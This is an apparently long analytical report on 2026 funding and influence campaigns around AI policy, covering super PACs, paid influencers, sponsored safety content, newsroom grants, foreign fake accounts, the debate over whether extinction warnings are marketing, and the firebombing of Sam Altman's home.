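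*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. If that condition covers the whole $40 million, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the public cannot identify from the filings. The condition also matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's gift can pay for the group's other work, which leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

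Adding up the committees' reported spending gives too high a total, because the committees transfer money to one another. Public First PAC, one of the three super PACs, had disbursed $4.4 million, including $4.3 million to the other two. Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, including $40 million to two other super PACs in its network.

### Election advertisements that leave out AI

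Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against candidates in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. One advertisement in Utah said that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another in Texas called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, the Utah advertisement through Think Big, which is aimed at Democrats, and the Texas one through American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans.

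Public First Action's super PACs did the same. In Texas they supported both a Republican and a Democrat, and their advertisements seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. None of the advertisements for these four candidates mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the networks' advertisements often left it out.

An advertisement that does not mention AI is unlikely to change what anyone believes about its dangers, but it may still change who writes the laws. Such an advertisement does not tell voters why its sponsor cares about the race. Someone who hears that Gober is loyal to Trump has no reason to suspect that the donors' main interest is AI regulation.

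The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that 42% of this, $21.3 million, was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for a New York seat. That is a very large amount for one primary, though the networks' total was small compared with political advertising across the 2026 elections, which had passed $11 billion by late October.

After the primaries the networks largely withdrew from close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the biggest network was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Sledge attributes this to the industry realising how unpopular AI had become. That fits the polls, but spending on safe seats also makes sense for an industry that wants allies in Congress, because those candidates are nearly certain to win.

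Because of this spending pattern, the midterm results are weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. A super PAC that backs candidates in safe seats will have a high success rate even if nobody watches its advertisements. Close races are not much better evidence, since a network may choose candidates who were already gaining ground. To measure the effect, a network would have to pick a set of similar districts, advertise in a random half of them and compare the results. Few donors would agree to leave half of their preferred candidates without advertising.

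### A supporter list at about a dollar a name

Build American AI did advertise about AI itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the group's launch that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The group wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI.

By early 2026 the group said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about $1.00 to $1.20 per person if all of them signed up through the advertisements. The advertisements, which had drawn 10 million to 12 million views by early March, asked people to provide their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home.

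Astroturfing means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. Whether this counts depends on what the group claims about the list. The people on it seem to be real, and nearly every campaign advertises for supporters. But "grassroots" suggests that they organised themselves, and submitting an email address is weak evidence of commitment. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

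Some supporters may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", and another asked for support for a national standard, so someone who wanted strict rules could easily have signed. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation Transformer found on the group's website was a template letter to legislators about clearing away "unnecessary regulations".

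A list like this can be useful even if hardly anyone on it acts. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Few of that group's advocates became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands as those of a few rich executives, because that could seem dismissive of their own constituents.

Build American AI also used influencers, in a two-phase campaign that WIRED reported in May 2026 and IBTimes UK summarised in *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in ordinary lifestyle videos, such as ones about family routines. In the second, marketing agencies offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. The agencies suggested scripts in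 which creators would raise the subject while cooking or looking after their children. Some creators refused. Some of the published posts were labelled as advertising, but viewers could not always see from the label who had paid for them.

Supporters of data centres have tried similar methods locally. *Manufactured consent* (Siewert, 2026) describes an effort to recruit people in Wisconsin to write paid social media posts in favour of a $15 billion data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. Applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could apply. A public relations consultant approached Charles Rathmann, a software analyst, who said he declined partly because the posts would not be labelled as paid. Vantage, the Denver company involved in the project, said that its partnerships are disclosed. Siewert documents no resulting posts and does not establish who was paying the consultant.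 In North Carolina, a group ran advertisements promoting data centres without revealing that the industry's trade association backed it.

### Following the tracked links

The most detailed evidence of undisclosed payments is in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026. It concerns Urban Legend, a marketing company that, according to earlier WIRED reporting, pays influencers for each click or other action they generate. To pay them correctly, the company has to track which influencer's link each reader used, and this tracking leaves evidence.

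When a reader clicks on a shortened link posted by an influencer, it usually goes first to an address at mycreator.studio, which contains a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the promoted article. The reader sees only the article, but an investigator can record every step. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, found more than 8,000 posts on X with links that passed through mycreator.studio. He sorted the links by destination and counted each destination as a campaign. Most of the campaigns had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen did, and more than 80 influencers had promoted those.

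TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* adds that the investigation found about 6,000 more posts through other campaign links and the influencers had roughly 14 million followers in total. The real audience for the AI posts is unknown, since many people probably follow several of these accounts and few followers see every post.

The redirects are observable, but Dowdell had to infer that they belonged to Urban Legend. The evidence for this is strong. Many of the links ended at web addresses with a tag that listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none listed only other sources. In 2021, links from a different address, which WIRED identified as Urban Legend's in 2022, were already passing through mycreator.studio.

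It is less certain that each influencer was paid for each post. In an archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023, Dowdell found terms promising creators fees for the actions they generate. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred tracked links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a link to the company. This makes payment likely, but nobody has published a receipt or contract for a particular AI post. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor.

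Some of the articles may have been advertisements too. The site Trending Politics filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

The evidence is weakest on who paid for the campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who had disputed how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but the investigation found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia paid for any of them. There were probably several clients, since a common theme was that OpenAI was "woke", and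 Build American AI, which is funded by OpenAI's president, would be unlikely to pay for that. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI, and their sponsors are also unknown.

Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, is itself an advocacy group. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit focused on AI safety, so it had a motive to look for misconduct by the industry. The Midas Project published its data, so sceptics can check the links themselves. But the data don't show who paid Urban Legend. Only the company and its clients can answer that, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

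### Sponsored warnings

Organisations that warn about existential risk also pay video creators, who can reach far more people than the organisations' own channels. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

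ControlAI's sponsorship did not require the host to agree with ControlAI. Hank Green, the science broadcaster behind SciShow, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, and he wants his viewers to hear a variety of opinions. But viewers of a sponsored episode still heard a presenter they already trusted talk about a subject that ControlAI had paid to bring to their attention.

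The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media fund that it planned to run at $100,000 a month. The application page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, offers support for "raising awareness and understanding" of AI, but it also says that companies are racing recklessly towards systems they cannot control. This makes the funder's opinion clear, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may not apply. The institute also made a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media, and it lists the grant publicly in *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

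The Frame Fellowship trains creators in San Francisco. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the programme's own account, says the fellowship chose 11 of more than 150 applicants for a course that ran from January to March 2026. The fellows received funding, studio space and mentoring, and produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. A second group started in September.

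Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. The rule didn't specify what they should conclude, and a video about automation at work would have satisfied it. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about AI and jobs. The organisers could influence the conclusions indirectly by choosing whom to admit. *Meet the Fellows*, their announcement of the second group, lists previous engagement with AI safety among the things they looked for.

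The advice fellows received is more troubling. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, was among those that supplied the programme's mentors. His video took off after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in the title, and he told the fellows about the change as an example of how to frame research for a large audience. He has since turned to fictional accounts of AI takeovers because, he said, stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". No one has shown that a sponsor asked for the new title, but someone whose income or influence depends on views has a reason to exaggerate without being told to.

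### Grants to newsrooms

Donors also pay for journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms for several months and pays them. It has supported work at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its funders include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

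In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in it, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have known this, but Tani does not report that the company identified any error in the article.

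Tarbell says it never directs assignments or angles, and people at three of the host companies said fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. Tani notes that some of the fellows' work has been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. But a funder can still influence the news by paying for extra reporters on one subject, because the public will probably read more about that subject even if every story is fair. An editorial firewall does not prevent this kind of influence, which is closer to agenda-setting than to framing.

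Conservative critics think the influence goes further. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the complaint in its title, and The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the fellowship as part of a billionaire's "AI Fear Factory". Neither title is evidence that a donor altered a story. Researchers could test the charge by having coders compare fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets, without knowing which articles the fellows wrote.

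AI companies also fund journalism. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that OpenAI already had arrangements with 19 publishers and news organisations when it agreed to pay for Axios newsrooms in four cities. A more serious allegation concerns Acutus, a site that describes its articles as independent reporting. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, summarises a Model Republic investigation of the site. The investigation found that only three of 94 articles seemed to be written by humans and that the site's ownership trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI. PauseAI and Model Republic are both critics of the industry, and an apparent trail does not prove that OpenAI controlled the site.

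These grants complicate the evidence about the campaigns. Transformer, which exposed how Build American AI acquired its supporters, is a Tarbell project. Wisconsin Watch has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, but it still published an unwelcome investigation of the paid posts about an OpenAI data centre and disclosed the grant under the article.

### Which side does more of it

The known sums are very unequal. The largest new group apart from Leading the Future is the Innovation Council, which a former White House aide set up to promote Trump's AI policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). The table mixes money raised, given and planned, so its rows cannot be added together.

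| Organisation | What it wants | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | $125 million | Received from named donors |
| Innovation Council | Support for Trump's AI policies | $100 million | Planned for the midterms |
| Build American AI | Federal instead of state rules | At least $10 million | Planned advertising until spring 2026 |
| Public First Action | Safety regulation | $40 million | Received from Anthropic |
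| Future of Life Institute's media fund | Content about AI's dangers | $1.2 million | Planned for a year, at the stated monthly rate |

Counting only named donations, Leading the Future has about three times as much money as Public First Action. Undisclosed gifts could change that ratio in either direction. "Industry" and "safety" are imperfect labels, since the safety side's largest known political donor is Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Public First Action describes its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", although Transformer put Anthropic's value at $380 billion.

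Both sides use nonprofits that can hide their donors. For individual messages, the worst secrecy documented so far is on the industry's side, where dozens of influencers seem to have taken money for posts that didn't name a sponsor. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute openly say they pay creators, and the institute publishes details of some grants. Journalists can look this up, but someone who comes across a video may still not know it was paid for. Nobody has yet checked a large sample of safety-funded videos for sponsorship labels, so part of the difference between the sides could come from where investigators have looked.

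The clearest false claims also helped the industry, though it is uncertain whether anyone paid for them. On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking a bill that would let Congress block such exports. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected their posts. Some said Democrats were behind the bill, though its sponsor and all its co-sponsors were Republicans. Others said it would help China get chips.

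Two of the posts had the same typo, a lower-case L instead of a capital I in "AI", and others shared unusual phrases. This is good evidence that the influencers copied from a common text, but much weaker evidence that they were paid. Allies also share talking points without being paid, and Model Republic acknowledges that there may have been no paid campaign.

The documented problems on the safety side are matters of emphasis, such as the "murder" title, and no comparable set of plain falsehoods has come to light. The Future of Life Institute's page for creators says "top AI experts agree" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Many do, but others, including Yann LeCun, do not, so a creator who relied on that page would probably overstate the consensus.

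Build American AI's campaign went further than the Frame Fellowship or ControlAI in scripting what people said. Its agencies reportedly supplied both the argument and the home setting to deliver it in. The Frame Fellowship required a particular subject, and ControlAI sponsored a presenter who disagreed with the group. These are only a few cases, and a complete comparison would need the contracts for sponsored videos from both sides, most of which are private.

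### Foreign accounts

Some campaigns about AI are run from abroad, though their clients may be anywhere. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparent fake accounts that have taken Nvidia's side on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025. They opposed limits on chip exports, attacked Anthropic over AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. Six of them once made the same point in nearly the same words.

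X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of these. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The same accounts support one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that they are run by a business that works for whoever pays. Nobody has shown that Nvidia hired them, and the company said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them.

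The best-documented Chinese operations pushed in the other direction. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The first group posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people running it worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and was linked to fake accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

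The posts about electricity were deceptive in a different way from the claim about stolen data. The operators based some of them on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting and linked to real news stories. A reader could have learned something true from such a post while being deceived about who wrote it and why.

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and it rated the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not seem to have worked, but it relied on OpenAI's findings, so it is not independent evidence. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and was a target. It is also best able to detect operators who use its own products, so it might have missed a more careful group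 using Chinese models.

In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted that OpenAI's findings would fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate over data centres. The meddling was real, but it cannot explain much of the opposition, because most Americans oppose having a data centre near them and almost nobody had reacted to the Chinese posts. A politician who used OpenAI's report to dismiss residents' complaints about their electricity bills would mislead the public about the source of those complaints.

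## The dispute over who gains from alarm

Each side can easily dismiss the other by pointing to the money behind these campaigns. Some critics of the AI industry say that companies talk about extinction to sell their products and steer regulation. Other critics accuse companies of hiding the danger, as cigarette makers once did. Some of the industry's defenders say that rich donors have paid for a panic. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can check what each accusation implies about dates, private opinions or lobbying.

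### Salesmanship, panic or concealment

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses the AI industry of using warnings of existential risk as marketing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of future catastrophe made those problems look small and let companies claim that only they could control what they had built. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the American industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

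The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think warnings of AI catastrophe are a form of advertising. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls "doomerism" another kind of AI hype, because anyone who says a system could kill everybody is also saying that it is very powerful. *The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, describes a 2023 forum that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. In their view, such numbers come from fantasy and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring real victims, such as a Detroit man whom police arrested in front of his young daughters after a false facial recognition match.

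In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt holds Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. She wants journalists who quote a warning to tell readers who paid for the work behind it. Few readers would know, for example, that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls waves of exaggerated alarm about new technologies "technopanics". In October 2025, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning to bend regulation to its own advantage.

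The tobacco comparison refers to a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives discussed research linking their product to disease. According to Kayser-Bril, they decided to call for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer. He thinks AI companies have done the reverse by playing up the dangers of their product, and adds that even the nuclear industry always played its dangers down. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI executives hide their fear from the press is closer to what the cigarette companies did.

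### Who had the idea first

AI companies did not invent the alarm about AI, which is older than they are. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and by 2009 a small community in California was arguing about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. When AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was already 5%.

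The idea seems to have spread from the forums to the companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Freethink that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has a reason to exaggerate his forum's importance, but some of his evidence is easy to check. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early contributor to LessWrong, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit.

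These dates refute the popular claim that chief executives made the whole thing up, but not Kayser-Bril's view that they more likely noticed how powerful the story was and used it. His other evidence is weaker. He points out that official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. That helps to date officials' interest, but the arrival of ChatGPT between 2021 and von der Leyen's speech could also explain it. He attributes the May 2023 extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. He also considers it duplicitous that executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it. This is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who started an AI company that year, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the letter calling for the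 moratorium.

Bender and Hanna argue that the people selling AI and the people warning about it often belong to the same circles. This point holds up better, though Hanna overstates it. *AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Hanna told KQED that its lead author works at OpenAI, but he had resigned the year before it came out because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly.

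The dates also count against the theory that donors created the panic. Vernor Vinge gave his warning long before Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried had money to give. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the movement lost one of its largest donors just before its message reached a mass audience. Earlier grants mattered because they paid for organisations that were ready to speak when reporters called. But Weiss-Blatt's own article contains a simpler explanation for much of the coverage, which is that alarming stories attract readers, so editors have a reason to run them even without donor funding. A Guardian writer said that an article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases, and an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared.

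### What insiders say in private

If the marketing accusation is right, people inside the companies should be less worried in private than their leaders say they are in public, whereas if the tobacco accusation is right and the companies are hiding the danger, they should be more worried.

The little evidence available favours the second prediction, at least at Anthropic, where colleagues publicly backed Coxon's account. But only a few safety researchers spoke up, and they probably chose that work because they were already worried. The case against tobacco companies became overwhelming when lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Nobody has published comparable documents from an AI company.

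Companies also differ in how they talk about AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's existing problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Critics of the industry, such as Bender and Hanna, often say the same. Clegg's position suited Meta, but that is no more reason to reject the argument when he makes it than when they do.

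### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Where an idea came from, why a company repeats it and whether it is true are separate matters. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from people's fear of fire, and houses still burn down. What a motive can do is reduce how much a warning should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not).

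Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. They believe a company is 80% likely to issue a warning if the danger is real and 40% likely if it is not, so a warning should double their odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If they then learn that the company would profit from the warning and was 80% likely to issue it whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no longer evidence and their estimate should return to 5%. It should fall below 5% only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

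The same rule applies to reassurance from a chip manufacturer and to claims from a researcher whose salary comes from Moskovitz's foundation. When everyone with an opinion seems to have a backer, the best evidence doesn't depend on anyone's word. An experiment that a rival laboratory can repeat is one example. The next best evidence is a statement that the speaker had to give something up to make. Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, which makes it less likely that he was lying for money, though he could still be wrong.

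### Warnings and lobbying

Critics disagree about what a company gains from talking about extinction. A 2023 editorial in Nature said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Sacks, by contrast, thinks Anthropic spreads fear because it wants regulation. Between these two theories, a company could be accused of self-interest whether it opposed a rule or supported it, so the details of each rule matter.

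In 2024, for example, a California bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate the year before that the government should license the most powerful models, but the company opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

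OpenAI supported regulation in general but opposed a specific law, as one would expect from the editorial in Nature, although a company can honestly prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Anthropic's record fits Sacks's theory better, but not very well. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would want rules that applied to them, and this bill's cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups. A sincerely worried company would also have supported the bill.

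Political donations are similarly mixed evidence. OpenAI endorsed the July 2026 letter about preparing for a slowdown, while its president helped fund the largest network opposing strict regulation. He gave his own money, so this may show disagreement within the company rather than deception by it. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. It is unclear whether Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down meets that test. Anthropic was ahead, so it had the most to lose from a slowdown, but holding every company to the same pace would also have kept it ahead.

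### What timing can prove

Sceptics often point out that a warning came just before a product launch or a share sale. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but said it would not release the full version because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and in November OpenAI released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The sequence looks suspicious, and the warning did bring publicity.

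A company is most likely to discover a new danger when it has a new model, which is also when it most wants attention. Honest and cynical companies would therefore both issue warnings around product launches. A warning could also easily coincide with a launch or funding round by chance. If a company has six such events a year, spread evenly, 174 days fall within two weeks of one, so a warning on a random date would have a nearly 50% chance of landing in that window. With 12 events a year, the chance would be about 95%.

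Timing could still count as evidence if researchers listed all of a company's warnings, including the forgotten ones, and found that they clustered before share sales but not before launches that raised no money. An internal email showing that the company planned a warning to attract investors would be much stronger evidence. Even that would explain only why the company spoke, and the danger might still be real.

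### Huw Price's argument for a low bar

Huw Price, who helped to found Cambridge's existential risk centre, thinks that the argument about motives has distracted people from a basic rule of safety. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) states that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this rule. They treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending one real case home would be much worse.

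His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the recommendation to delay the launch, and managers at the engineers' company overruled it. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

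For AI, Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound, and it is generous, since a one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people still means 800 expected deaths. Even 0.01%, the ceiling Yann LeCun put on his own estimate, is a thousand times higher than Price's limit. Without claiming that catastrophe is likely, Price objects that the editors of Nature called such concerns "fearmongering" and questioned scientists' motives, when they could not have had the expertise to be sure enough that the scientists were wrong.

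The usual reply is that this reasoning would justify endless fears. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return with a fortune the next day. If the victim finds this unlikely, the mugger promises more, until even a tiny chance of the reward seems worth the wallet. In the same way, anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster could demand everyone's attention. Price accepts that the point is reasonable and says people have to rely on experts to screen out the silly cases. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

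That answer is reasonable, but it depends on estimates with no track record and on a judgment about who counts as an expert. The principle also does not determine which way to act. If there is even a small chance that Good was right in 1965 to want the machine built early, the same low threshold applies to the danger of building it too late.

Price's rule is strongest as an argument for investigating a danger. A doctor will keep someone with mild chest pain in hospital overnight, but will not operate on the same evidence. Likewise, a small chance of extinction easily justifies research and safety tests, because their downsides are small compared with the possible loss. A worldwide ban would have much larger downsides, including medicines delayed or never developed, so its supporters need better evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it.

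### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 the argument about who benefits from alarm turned to who was to blame for violence. Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

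The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) summarises the federal complaint. Police found Moreno-Gama with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to prosecutors, he wrote that he had tried to kill Altman and asked others to join him. The document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

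People began to assign blame within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Others replied that AI executives had often given the same warnings. Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have played a part, but in the same blog post he called fear of AI justified, as SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports.

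Some reports made the violence look more widespread than it was. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, but Axios still used the plural in its headline, *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026).

The court record gives some support for a link between the attack and warnings about extinction. A document attributed to Moreno-Gama gives extinction as a reason, and eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes earlier online posts in which he called AI development "a race to the grave". He had posted in a Discord server linked to the PauseAI community under the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. A PauseAI representative condemned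 the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had no formal role.

Mental illness is another possible explanation for the attack. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. At a bail hearing, his lawyer said that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis and had begun to see a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The prosecutor answered that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking into whether a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout was a co-conspirator.

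ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not seeking it at that point. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

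Both explanations could be true. Illness might explain why he became violent, and fear of extinction why he chose Altman. A trial is unlikely to determine what role each played, because attempted murder depends on what a defendant intended, not on where he got the idea. Even a conviction would not show that any particular article, speech or forum post caused the attack.

Belief in the danger is not enough to make someone violent. In the October ABC News poll, a third of American adults, or nearly 90 million people, saw a high risk of extinction from AI, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Alarming language could still make such attacks somewhat more likely, but one case is far too little evidence to measure that. People also make threats over AI issues other than extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data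 centre. The councillor said he found a note that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Princeton-based group had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the newspaper that blaming the AI safety community was wrong. But he said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so the community should work continuously to prevent radicalisation. People who warn about extinction can accept that responsibility without withdrawing the warning, because an attack by someone who believed it would not reduce whatever danger AI poses.

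## Historical cases of leaders using fear

Hermann Göring described how leaders persuade people to fight when the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert visited his prison cell at Nuremberg on 18 April 1946. Göring had been Hitler's chosen successor and the head of the German air force, and he was on trial for war crimes. He said that "the people can always be brought to the bidding of the leaders", who only have to say that the country is under attack and accuse pacifists of endangering it. Gilbert objected that people in a democracy have a say through their representatives, and that only Congress can declare war for the United States. Göring replied that the method works the same way in any country.

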